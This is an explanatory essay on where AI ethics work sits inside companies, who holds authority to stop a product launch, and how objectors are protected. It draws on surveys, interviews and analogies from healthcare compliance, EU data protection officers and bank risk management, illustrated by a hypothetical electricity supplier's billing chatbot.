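# Organisational culture and AI safety: where ethics sits in a firm, who can halt a launch, and how objectors are protected

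## How an AI product reaches launch and who can say no

Before an AI product reaches the public, someone inside a company proposes it, others build and test it, and a person with enough authority approves its release. Much research on AI safety concerns the systems themselves, for example how to make a model accurate or hard to misuse. Research on organisations starts from the observation that a company can know about a danger and release the product anyway. Whether it does depends on who hears of the problem, who has the right to stop the release, and what happens to the employee who raised it.

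Responsible AI is the work of finding and reducing the harm that a firm's AI systems may cause, including harm that breaks no law. The people assigned to this work are the firm's ethics function, whatever their team is called. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study based on 25 interviews, mostly with people who did this work at technology and consulting firms, found them in responsible AI, trust and safety, and civic integrity teams. The field is young, and Saviano, a speaker at the business school MIT Sloan, estimated that ethics and governance practices trail companies' adoption of AI by at least a couple of years.

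### One chatbot, from idea to release

Suppose an electricity supplier wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about bills, tariffs and missed payments. The supplier divides its work in an ordinary way.

The proposal comes from a product manager, who decides what a product should do, sets its priorities and coordinates its release. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a job that runs from the first idea through delivery and later revision. Product managers often come from business, psychology or design, and act as go-betweens for engineers, customers and the commercial side. At the supplier, the product manager writes a case for the chatbot, citing shorter queues and a smaller call centre, and a senior executive funds it.

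Engineers then build the chatbot by licensing a general-purpose language model from the company that trained it, connecting it to the supplier's help pages and billing records, and writing the instructions that govern its replies. IT staff decide which records the chatbot can read, secure them and keep the service running. Lawyers check what the chatbot may tell a customer about disconnection, whether the use of personal data is lawful, and what the contract with the model's developer allows.

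The engineers test whether the chatbot's answers are correct and whether the system can handle heavy use. The ethics staff write to it as a customer with poor English would, or as someone who cannot pay this month. They might find that it steers people in debt towards the repayment plan with the highest monthly instalments, because it has been instructed to recover arrears quickly. Some households would run out of money as a result. A lawyer could still clear the chatbot, because everything it says is true and every plan is legal, and the IT staff would have no reason to notice the problem.

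New York City published an AI action plan in October 2023, with principles of accountability and fairness and a new post to oversee them. By early 2024, reporters had found that the city's chatbot for small businesses was misinforming owners about labour law and licensing, and sometimes suggesting actions that could break the rules. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, uses the case to show how far practice can lag behind published principles.

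An AI product must pass one or more launch gates, points before release at which named people must approve it. The electricity supplier has a single gate, a review meeting two weeks before the planned date. *AI Ethics for Product Management*, guidance from the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body, recommends checks at more points: an ethical impact assessment before development starts, audits during it, testing with varied groups of users before launch, and monitoring afterwards. Ethics staff often first see a product late in development. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, several described product teams that came to them after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when any serious change threatened the deadline. One recalled that such teams weren't hostile but replied, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

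### Advising, approving, stopping and overriding

At the supplier's review meeting, the ethics lead explains the repayment problem and asks for a month to fix it. The outcome depends on which power the ethics lead holds.

An ethics lead who only advises gives an opinion that the executive may ignore. An approver gives consent that the launch requires, and can block a product by withholding it, but only at the gate and only on the matters that the gate covers. Stop authority is a wider, recognised right to halt or delay a launch. Its holder can use it even the evening before release, when nobody has asked for a signature. An override is a decision by someone more senior to launch despite a stop.

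People who disagree, including advisers, can also escalate the dispute, which means passing it to a more senior person or body for decision. When an adviser escalates, the launch date stands in the meantime unless someone with stop authority delays it. An executive who overrides a stop has to make a decision that others can see and later question, whereas ignoring an adviser may require no action at all.

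The table shows the supplier's arrangement. Other firms divide authority differently, and the rules that make the right to stop a launch strong or weak vary a good deal.

| Who | Part in the chatbot's launch | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Proposes the chatbot, sets features and dates, calls the review | Recommends launch; can shift the date a little; has no written right to stop |
| Engineers | Build and test it | Advise; can report a failed test |
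| Lawyers | Check consumer law, data protection and contracts | Approve on legal matters, advise on the rest |
| IT staff | Connect it to customer records, secure it, run it | Approve on security; can switch it off in an emergency |
| Ethics function | Looks for harm, lawful harm included | Advises |
| Senior executive | Funds it and gives the final approval | Approves, stops, overrides |
| Board | Sets how much risk the company accepts; appoints the chief executive | Can stop or override, but rarely sees a single product |
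| Internal audit | Checks later whether the process worked | Reports to the board; decides nothing about the launch |

The supplier has at least settled who holds which power. Many firms have not, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article, which is based on interviews with over 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives. In most cases nobody had decided who signs off a fairness review or what happens when someone raises a concern, and teams often lacked the political leverage to slow or stop a project on ethical grounds. The ethics workers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* likewise wanted their leaders to give them authority to require changes before launch. These are small samples of volunteers. For the 2023 study, researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some citing non-disclosure agreements. The interviews show that some ethics staff at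 large firms lack formal power, but not how common this is.

### Safety culture

A table of powers doesn't show whether anyone uses them. That depends on the firm's safety culture, the shared habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with speed or revenue. The member of staff who first notices the repayment problem, late on a Friday, can write it up or let it go. The executive can treat a month's delay as normal or as somebody's failure.

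The nuclear industry has worked on safety culture for longer than software companies have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* of 2011 defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that come from a collective commitment, by leaders and individuals, to "emphasize safety over competing goals". The nine traits it lists include leaders whose decisions show a commitment to safety, prompt correction of problems, a questioning attitude, and a workplace where staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The commission had issued a separate policy on raising concerns in 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant suffered retaliation for whistleblowing.

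The NRC singles out conflicts between safety and production, schedule or cost, and that part of its definition applies most easily to software. A chatbot is very different from a reactor, but its launch date is also a schedule goal. Incentives add to the pressure to meet it. "We're rewarded for shipping the model," one practitioner told interviewers for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, who found that companies mostly judge AI staff on speed, accuracy and delivery.

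### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large firms divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". The first line is the business, which sells the product and is responsible for its risks. The second is a separate function, such as risk management or compliance, which provides expertise and challenges what the business does. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

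British financial regulators had noticed firms using the scheme by 2003, and it spread quickly after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published the best-known version in 2013 and dropped "defence" from the name in 2020. On July 8, 2026, the IIA replaced its earlier text with a new statement that keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

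*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) gives the most detailed application of the model to AI companies. First-line responsibility runs from the manager of an individual AI product up to the executive in charge of product development. At the electricity supplier, the product manager and the executive are therefore responsible for the risk from the repayment problem, rather than the ethics function that discovered it. The Chartered IIA's *New lines*, a commentary on the 2020 version of the model, also places IT in the first line, alongside support functions such as human resources and building services. Schuett puts lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for compliance, and in the second if they only write opinions and have no decision power.

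It isn't obvious where an ethics function belongs. It supplies expertise and challenge, as a second-line body does, but Schuett observes that ethics, safety and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and thinks companies should arguably avoid giving them second-line duties. An ethics board independent of management could take on third-line work instead.

The three-lines scheme gives the second line no veto over a launch. Its role is "support, monitoring, and challenge", which amounts to advice with some authority. The later edition of the IIA's 2020 version adds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", even when their heads report to the board. Internal auditors cannot stop a product either, because they protect their independence by staying out of management decisions. The power to halt a launch therefore rests with the executives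 and, above them, the board, which can replace a chief executive who keeps putting profit before safety. A company that wants its second line to be able to stop launches has to add that right itself.

Critics have found other weaknesses in the model. Schuett reports the argument of Arndorfer and Minto, two writers on bank supervision, that first-line managers have usually had incentives to choose profit over caution, and that second-line staff are too close to them and often lack the expertise to challenge them. Having several layers of oversight may also lead each layer to rely on the others. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Schuett also found no public sign that the big technology companies or AI research labs had adopted it. Here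 the model is mostly useful for asking who owns a risk and who is supposed to object.

### When the product is a frontier model

If the supplier's chatbot goes wrong, it harms the supplier's customers, and the supplier can switch it off. The chatbot runs on a language model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer's decision to release a model affects every product other firms build on it. The people at the supplier's review meeting can pick a different model or restrict what the chatbot does, but they have no say in the release.

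A customer-service chatbot can do little damage before customers use it, but a frontier model can do damage while it is still inside the company. An approval step just before launch comes too late to prevent that damage. A thief could steal the model before then, and testing its hazardous abilities may involve giving it tools and network access that it could misuse during the test.

Some developers therefore attach conditions to development as well as release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these companies' published policies, quotes the rules of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level of safeguards for deployment, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. A four-member governance board oversees this: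 the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The reviewers still gave G42 zero for naming an owner for each key risk, because its framework does not mention risk owners, the people responsible for watching particular risks.

### Two disputed claims

Advice on AI governance often recommends placing the ethics function outside the legal and IT departments. Lawyers check whether a system is legal and IT staff check whether it is secure and works, so both can miss harm caused by a system that meets those tests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East found that responsible AI work housed in compliance, privacy or risk departments tends to start after the important product decisions have been made. One expert quoted in the trade publication Computer Weekly wants the ethics role to report to the chief executive, the risk committee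 or the board, with power to pause a model. Another says the role typically sits under the chief data officer, or under the chief information officer where that person is responsible for data and AI.

Others doubt that it matters so much which department handles ethics. Microsoft's *Design a system for AI governance* accepts either an independent ethics office or one inside a risk, compliance or legal team. Legal departments already review projects across a company, and managers are used to heeding them, whereas a new office may have a good reporting line but nobody who needs its approval. G42 put its general counsel on the board that oversees its models. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce says the problem is that security, product and legal teams work separately, with no central function to coordinate them.

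The other recommendation is to give product managers the power to halt launches. They know the product early and control much of its schedule, and the IEEE Standards Association treats ethics as a core part of their discipline rather than a matter for legal teams. But their targets also depend on shipping, a weakness Arndorfer and Minto saw in the first line of defence at banks. An ethics worker in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way".

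People who argue about whether product managers "can" stop a product do not always mean the same power. Most product managers can already routinely delay a feature by a week or two. A recognised right to refuse a launch, which a superior would have to override openly, is a much larger power.

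## Whether ethics should sit outside the legal and IT departments

Suppose the electricity supplier promises to move its ethics lead "outside" legal and IT. It could have the ethics lead report to the chief executive instead of the general counsel (the company's top lawyer) or the chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT. It could give the ethics function its own budget. Or it could hire ethics staff who are neither lawyers nor engineers and give them their own office and professional standards.

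Each change deals with a different problem. The ethics lead's boss sets the lead's pay and often decides which concerns reach the board. Whoever holds the budget can cancel the testing that found the repayment problem. Professional background affects what people look for, so a lawyer and a social worker will notice different things in the same chatbot transcript.

A company can move ethics out of the legal department without changing who it reports to or giving it more money. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Where the privacy office led AI governance, 34% of respondents said the most senior person responsible reported to the general counsel. Such an office may look separate on an organisation chart but still have to report bad news through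 the company's top lawyer. Budgets were under $100,000 for about two-thirds of the programmes run by privacy, legal or IT, and for 61% of those run by an "ethics and compliance" department.

A company that moves ethics out of its legal department may still give the job to a lawyer. *Management Structures and Functions* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews and a survey from 2017 to 2019 on how companies managed the ethics of data analytics and AI. More than half of the individuals in charge of ethical risk came from legal or compliance work.

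### The legal department

An in-house lawyer has one client, the company. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states follow in some form, make this explicit. The households that would run out of money under the chatbot's repayment plans are not clients, so the lawyer owes them far less. A good lawyer may well care about them and mention them, but the lawyer's assignment is to determine whether the supplier is legally exposed, and in this case it mostly isn't.

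The same rules give lawyers a duty to escalate that ethics staff usually lack. A lawyer who knows of a violation of law likely to cause the organisation substantial injury must normally take it to someone higher up, and to the board if necessary. The repayment problem wouldn't trigger this duty, because it breaks no law and the injury falls on customers.

A memo predicting that some customers will be unable to buy food helps the engineers who have to fix the chatbot, but it also helps anyone who later sues the supplier, because it proves that the company knew. A cautious lawyer may therefore suggest a phone call instead. If a new product manager wants to reuse the design in another product six months later, nobody can find out why the first team worried about it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, ruling that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, wrote that the company had trained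 its employees not to create "bad" evidence. The case was not about AI ethics, but a company with the same habit would struggle to learn from its near misses.

People who have run ethics from inside legal departments give a more favourable account. One of them told Hirsch and colleagues that the legal department checks uses of data throughout the company, so it already has people who can spot ethical problems. A new ethics office has to build that network, and until then it relies on staff to tell it about their projects.

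Another interviewee had moved from the compliance department into legal and thought it an improvement, because compliance staff were used to bright-line rules and checklists, whereas lawyers were used to judging risks under uncertainty. This suggests that lawyers do more than ask whether something is permitted. Others in the same study wanted distance from the law. One chief executive told a newly hired privacy head, "I want compliance out of your title", because the job was to keep customers' trust. In one company, the strategy office had pushed for a data ethics function, rather than legal, privacy or compliance.

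According to IAPP, the legal and data protection department at Randstad, a global recruitment company, noticed the possible legal implications of machine learning as early as 2018. It brought in IT, and together they wrote a first set of AI principles in 2019. The department still runs AI governance, but Randstad also has a Data Ethics Advisory Board, which focuses on ethical questions and can take them up without waiting for the AI steering committee to ask.

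The remaining argument for putting ethics in the legal department is privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications between lawyers and clients out of court. If a company suspects its hiring software discriminates, its engineers may be reluctant to test for it because a bad result could become evidence against the company. When a lawyer commissions the test to give legal advice, the engineers can write down what they find with less fear.

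Employees often overestimate the protection of attorney-client privilege. Under the US Supreme Court's 1981 *Upjohn* decision, it covers what employees tell company lawyers so the company can get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into a product discussion doesn't make it legal advice. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that communications with in-house lawyers get no such protection in the European Commission's competition investigations. The privilege belongs to the company, so ethics staff who do their frankest work under it can't share that work with outside researchers or the public unless the company agrees.

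So legal privilege helps most when a firm is investigating a specific suspected breach of the law. It is a poor basis for the ordinary work of an ethics function, because much of that work concerns lawful harm and is useful only if it is shared among engineers, designers and product managers.

### The IT department

Only the IT staff in a company know which records feed a system, which version is running, and what it does when a customer's file is incomplete. The lawyer and the ethics lead at the electricity supplier depend on IT for an accurate description of the chatbot they are reviewing.

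IT can also build a rule into software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a healthcare analytics company whose teams wrote an ethics checklist and added it to the pipeline that releases new models. A team must complete the checklist, which covers validation of the training data, consultation with stakeholders and foreseeable harms, before a model reaches production. At TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, the Data & Trust Office worked with the technology team on an internal platform that gives employees access to approved AI tools. The platform includes outside companies' models, but TELUS hosts and controls them, IAPP reports. This approach relies less on employees reading a policy about which tools to avoid.

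Placing ethics in the IT department is a problem because companies judge IT on delivery. A CIO is expected to launch a chatbot on time, within budget and without a security breach, so delaying it by a month to protect customers in debt counts as a missed target. Engineers may also end up assessing their own work. In some of the companies that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East studied, the teams that built the models also ran the fairness assessments. A compliance officer at one company described a checklist that engineers and compliance staff went through together, with "no independent verification".

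Technical staff may also lack the training to ask the right question. In Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers*, Brandon Purcell of the research firm Forrester gives the example of hiring software. A data scientist can define fairness as giving the job to the most qualified candidate and test whether the software does that. Someone trained in ethics would also ask how the company decided who counts as qualified, and whether the data behind that decision were already skewed. Purcell is also reluctant to give this work to data protection officers, who he thinks are unlikely to know enough about how models are trained and tested.

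"IT" covers different people in different firms, which confuses the argument. At the supplier, IT connects and secures a model that another company trained. At a software company, engineering may build the product while IT only looks after laptops and email. The objection to self-review applies to whoever built or chose the system, whatever their department is called, so moving ethics from IT into engineering would not resolve it.

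Both cases are based on what lawyers and technologists are paid to do, which is a weakness because individuals often behave better than their incentives suggest. But a company choosing a structure has to plan for ordinary weeks, when the general counsel is busy with a lawsuit and the CIO is late on three projects. In those weeks, both will probably follow their incentives.

### Where companies put the work

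The interviews by Hirsch and colleagues suggest that many companies never deliberately chose where to put data ethics. Most of the companies interviewed had given it to a chief privacy officer or another privacy manager, because colleagues already took awkward questions about data to them. "We've become the de facto ethics team," one manager said. The other common choice was legal or compliance. Only 17% of survey respondents had a data ethics officer or similar, while almost 90% had a chief privacy officer. The researchers had recruited companies unusually committed to data ethics for the interviews and thought the survey sample probably leaned the same way, so the typical company in 2019 was likely further behind.

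Later surveys disagree about who is in charge, and the disagreement follows the profession of the people answering.

| Survey | Who answered | Who ran AI governance or data ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | Companies in 2019, probably keener on data ethics than most | Mostly privacy or legal |
| IAPP | More than 670 people in spring 2024, from a privacy association's annual survey | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17%, data governance 10%, ethics and compliance 6%, security 5% |
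| McKinsey and Stanford University | Nearly 500 people at companies in several regions, from December 2025 | Mainly technology, information security and compliance |
| IANS and Artico Search | 514 heads of information security, in 2025 and 2026 | Head of security at smaller firms, CIO at mid-sized ones, chief AI officer at the largest |

Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, conceded in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that asking privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". The bank MUFG (2026) reproduced the McKinsey and Stanford result, which comes from Stanford's annual AI Index. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes another finding from the same index, that companies had moved ownership of AI governance from data and analytics teams towards dedicated AI governance roles, whose number grew 17% in a year.

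The security chiefs' survey has the best breakdown by company size (Hinton, 2026, *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*). At companies with under $1 billion in revenue, the head of information security most often had primary accountability, at 26%. Between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was the CIO, at 38%. Above $10 billion, it was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%, though only 73 respondents worked at companies that large. At every size, between 15% and 19% said no single executive was accountable. Only 21% of the largest companies, and 9% of the rest, had a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

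All these surveys use the term "AI governance" or "ethical risk", which covers less than responsible AI in some firms and more in others. A respondent whose company keeps a register of AI tools to satisfy a regulator could truthfully give the same answer as one whose colleagues test products for harms that are legal. Still, the surveys show that firms usually add the work to an existing department. IAPP found very few with a stand-alone department for responsible AI.

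IAPP also tried to identify which department does this work best. It asked respondents whether they were confident their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. The figure was 74% where ethics and compliance led the work, 67% where privacy did, and 36% where IT did. IAPP concludes that the privacy department or the ethics and compliance department is probably the better choice, and IT a poor one.

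This finding is weak support for moving ethics out of IT. Respondents' confidence doesn't show how well their organisations perform, and because the AI Act is a law, the question measures the sort of compliance that a legal department could handle. At most about 40 respondents could have worked where ethics and compliance led. Their employers were also much bigger, averaging 43,460 employees against 24,565 for the whole sample, and bigger companies can afford better governance generally. Organisations that left the work to IT were less likely to use AI at all, and some of their staff may have lacked confidence because nobody had started preparing.

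IT led 17% of programmes overall, but 22% of those where respondents complained that the organisation's expectations about AI were unclear. This is consistent with companies handing AI governance to IT because AI is a kind of software, without deciding what they wanted IT to do.

The strongest evidence that an ethics team's place in the firm affects its work comes from interviews in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Teams in compliance, privacy or risk departments tended to come in late. One head of responsible AI said, "We're consulted only after the product is built, not while it's being designed." A legal adviser recalled several pilots that worked technically but stalled over possible misuse, because nobody had raised the question at the start.

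But the choice of department was only part of one of the three obstacles the researchers identified. One was an accountability gap, meaning a lack of clear ownership. Another was a strategy gap, meaning that ethics was separate from the decisions that make money, and the problem of departments acting late belongs here. The third was a shortage of staff, time and usable tools. One data scientist at a financial institution had a free fairness toolkit but never used it because it came with no guidance on when or how to do so. The remedy the researchers saw working was to name a responsible AI lead for each important project and put that person in the development team, which brings ethics closer to the builders.

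That remedy is in tension with the claim that ethics must sit outside the legal and IT departments. An ethics lead who works with the engineers every day will hear about the repayment problem early, but will also find it harder to tell them that their launch should be delayed.

### Compliance officers in American healthcare

US healthcare regulators have argued over the legal half of the claim for much longer. Hospitals and other providers bill the government for treating patients, and most employ a compliance officer to prevent fraudulent billing. In November 2023 the inspector general of the US health department (OIG) published general guidance on how to organise this work. Under the guidance, the compliance officer should report directly to the chief executive or the board, and should not lead or report to the legal or financial functions or give the organisation legal or financial advice.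 Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) counts these recommendations among the agency's strongest statements on the subject.

In its earlier guidance for hospitals, the agency had already objected to putting compliance under the general counsel, as *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* recounts. It had also largely required the two to be separate in corporate integrity agreements, according to Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023). Healthcare companies typically sign these agreements when they settle fraud cases with the government.

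The inspector general reasons that a compliance officer should be free of other duties that might impair the ability to "identify and raise compliance risks", as quoted in Corporate Compliance Insights' *OIG Compliance Program Guidance*. A general counsel may have to defend the company against the allegation that the compliance officer is investigating. One person can't do both jobs well, and a compliance officer who reports to the general counsel will hesitate to produce findings that make the defence harder.

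Crowell & Moring's *OIG Issues Updated General Compliance Program Guidance* notes that, under the guidance, the compliance officer should also not be responsible, directly or indirectly, for delivering healthcare. This is the closest healthcare parallel to the argument for keeping ethics outside IT, since the person who checks the work should not also be in charge of doing it. The inspector general accepts some other combinations. For example, a compliance officer may also serve as privacy officer if the company provides enough resources for both roles.

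A commentator in *Risk Managers Valued in Compliance Program Guidance from OIG* says that healthcare organisations often ask whether their general counsel can also serve as compliance officer, and that no clear legal mandate forbids it.

In *Creating a Culture of Compliance* (2014), Michele DeStefano, a law professor at the University of Miami, argued against regulators' push to separate compliance from the legal department. DeStefano objected mainly that a separate department doesn't by itself change how employees behave, and that regulators had favoured the structure without good evidence that it works. Separate departments also end up handling overlapping questions and may guard information from each other, and compliance can lose the standing that the general counsel has with senior executives. This loss of standing is the most important problem for AI ethics, which is a younger and usually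 weaker function than healthcare compliance. An ethics lead who reports directly to an unresponsive chief executive is probably worse off than one who reports to a general counsel whom everyone obeys.

The inspector general and DeStefano are partly answering different questions. The inspector general asks who will report a crime when the company would rather not hear about it, and reporting it conflicts severely with the defence lawyer's role. DeStefano asks what makes thousands of employees behave well when nobody is investigating them. Responsible AI involves some of the first question and a great deal of the second. The healthcare rule is also justified by a conflict over broken laws, whereas the main complaint about lawyers in AI ethics is that they pay too little attention to harm that is legal.

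### Data protection officers in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better test of whether ethics should sit outside the IT department. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law, monitors compliance, and deals with the regulator. Like the supplier's ethics lead, the officer has no power to stop a project.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must involve its data protection officer properly and in good time in everything that concerns personal data, and must provide the resources to do the job. It may not instruct the officer on how to carry out the tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The regulation does not specify which department the officer must belong to, and the officer may be an outside contractor. The officer may also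 have other duties, as long as they don't create a conflict of interest.

The Court of Justice explained that last condition in *X-FAB Dresden*, decided on February 9, 2023. A German employee was both data protection officer and chair of the works council, the body that represents staff. The company removed him as data protection officer in December 2017, at the request of the regional data protection authority, and he sued. The court held that a conflict may exist when the officer's other duties include deciding why and how personal data is processed. National courts must judge each case on its facts, including the organisation's structure and rules. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for the company that June. It found that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with the post, because the council decides what it will use employees' data for.

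A head of IT would clearly struggle to pass this test, because much of the job is choosing how the company processes data. In guidelines revised in 2017, European data protection authorities had already listed the head of IT among conflicting positions, along with the chief executive and the heads of marketing and human resources. The list did not include in-house lawyers, but the authorities did warn of a possible conflict when an outside data protection officer represents the organisation in court on a data protection matter. This resembles the inspector general's worry about defence lawyers.

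Applied to AI ethics, the court's test separates people by what they decide. At the electricity supplier, a lawyer who only advises could also serve as ethics lead, but the CIO who picked the model could not, nor could the product manager who told the chatbot to recover arrears quickly. An ethics specialist outside both departments would also fail the test if the company had put that specialist in charge of designing the chatbot. This seems a better rule than a ban on two departments, because it still applies if the company moves the conflicting decisions to another department.

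The GDPR's other protections may matter more than its rule on conflicts of interest. If an ethics lead takes instructions from nobody, reports to top management and can't be punished for unwelcome advice, that provides most of what people hope to gain by moving ethics outside the legal and IT departments, without having to move it. But someone has to enforce these protections. A data protection officer can turn to a regulator and the courts, while an ethics lead whose protections come from an internal policy depends on the goodwill of the people who wrote it.

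### Risk managers at banks

Healthcare and data protection provide little evidence about results, but banking provides more. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) examined whether banks with a strong and independent risk management function took fewer dangerous risks.

One study covered more than 70 large, publicly listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1995 to 2010. It used public filings to build an index for each company. The index recorded whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also recorded how often the board's risk committee met and whether the committee's independent directors had banking experience. Pay was included as a sign of how much the bank valued the risk officer's objections.

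The main outcome was tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli measured it by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better operating and stock market results during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

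This is the best quantitative evidence that an independent control function is worth having, and it counters a common complaint that such functions only cost money. But it is little help in deciding whether ethics should sit outside the legal and IT departments, because the index measures rank, pay and the board's attention. A chief risk officer with an executive's salary could have scored well while reporting to the general counsel, and one with a junior title would have scored badly even if they had a separate department.

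The correlation also may not show that powerful risk officers reduce losses. A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and separately avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done nearly as well with a weaker officer. Comparing earlier scores with later losses makes it less likely that losses caused the appointments, but it doesn't account for lasting differences in how cautious banks are.

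Even if the effect is real, AI companies differ from banks in ways that could weaken it. A bank that makes reckless loans eventually loses its own money, so a risk officer who warns against them is protecting shareholders, and the share price reflects whether the warnings worked. When a chatbot steers poor customers into bad repayment plans, the company may gain, and its share price could rise on the day the harm begins. Bank risk managers also had decades of data on defaults and supervisors who could demand to see their calculations, whereas an ethics lead is often warning about something that has never happened. An ethics function might copy every feature in Ellul and Yerramilli's index and still lose arguments that a bank's risk officer would win.

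### What a change of department can fix

Moving the ethics lead from under the CIO to the chief executive would have some definite benefits at the electricity supplier. The CIO could no longer soften a report on a chatbot that the CIO had promised to deliver, or hold a delayed launch against the ethics lead in an appraisal. If the lead had reported to the general counsel, the move would make it easier to keep ordinary written records and to raise harms that break no law. The healthcare and data protection rules exist because regulators kept encountering such conflicts of interest.

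The move would not change the timing of the review meeting, two weeks before launch, or give the ethics lead power to delay the chatbot. The product manager's targets would still depend on shipping it. Isabella Grandi of the IT services company NTT Data told Computer Weekly that most places add ethical oversight to someone's existing job, often in data governance or legal, "with limited influence". Someone in a separate ethics role can also have little influence. Ryan Mangan, founder of the software firm EfficientEther, said in the same article that an AI ethics officer without a place among top executives and a real veto risks being "just another mid-tier badge".

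People can also bypass an ethics function wherever it sits. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 47% of those who make decisions about AI knew that their organisation had bypassed its own governance processes to deploy AI faster. A team in a hurry has no more reason to wait for an ethics office on the executive floor than for one in the legal department, and it may forget the more distant office more easily.

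Frank Buytendijk, a digital ethicist at the research firm Gartner, warned in Computer Weekly that when ethics has its own officer, the rest of the organisation may come to think that officer is responsible for making the right decisions, and stop trying to make them itself. He prefers an advisory board to which project managers can bring a dilemma without losing control of their project, and says that companies with such boards almost always follow the advice. That may be because the advice is good, or because managers only bring questions on which they would accept a no.

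LaLonde and Jones (2026) reject a "standalone function focused primarily on compliance" in *Digital Risk Report 2026*, IAPP's study of the wider field of digital risk. They want risk staff with mixed backgrounds involved in strategy at the highest levels. Mastercard comes close to this. In 2022 it merged its privacy and data strategy teams' work on AI into one programme, whose core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer jointly chair the council that reviews anything potentially high-risk. Mastercard's ethics function is hard to place either inside or outside the legal department, and this does not seem to cause the company problems.

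Ethics therefore doesn't always need to sit outside legal and IT, but the head of the function shouldn't be someone who built the product, promised its delivery date or may have to defend it in court. A company with a respected general counsel and no money for a separate ethics office may do better to leave its ethics staff in the legal department, with a guaranteed route to the board that doesn't pass through the general counsel. If the electricity supplier could make only one change, it should probably keep its current structure and invite the ethics lead to the first meeting about the chatbot, when someone proposes that it should recover arrears quickly.

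## How firms spread responsibility for AI across the organisation

The electricity supplier's ethics lead can attend the first meeting about one chatbot. If the supplier starts thirty AI projects in a year, the lead will miss most of the first meetings and nearly all the small decisions that follow. The repayment problem began with a small decision, when somebody doing an ordinary job wrote an instruction to recover arrears quickly and had no reason to think it needed an ethics specialist.

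The argument for treating responsible AI as a capability of the whole firm is that harm often starts in the work of people outside the ethics function, so a firm's safety depends on whether those people can recognise it and act on it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. They concluded that good practice depends more on conditions across the organisation than on any one tool or person.

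### What the capability consists of

To spread responsibility for AI across the organisation, a firm needs at least six things: skills, staff time, tools, incentives, decision rights and senior backing. If one is missing, the others can be wasted.

In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even people whose job is responsible AI often lacked the necessary skills. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting data on people's sex, which often fails because other data, such as job history, can stand in for it. Others ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. An engineer at the supplier could similarly check that the chatbot treats men and women alike and wrongly conclude that it has no ethical problems.

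Better tools would only partly help. Most fairness toolkits test a model's outputs, and the standard ones suit systems that sort people into categories, such as good and bad credit risks. They are much less useful for a chatbot that steers someone towards an unaffordable plan over ten messages. Without a suitable tool, the supplier's staff have to read the transcripts themselves, and will probably read only a few dozen.

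Ethics work takes time, and the staff who do it usually have to fit it into the product team's timetable and budget. In several studies, they said this allowed only a superficial check for bias. Practitioners at start-ups recognised that the work mattered but reported even less room for it because their companies were trying to survive.

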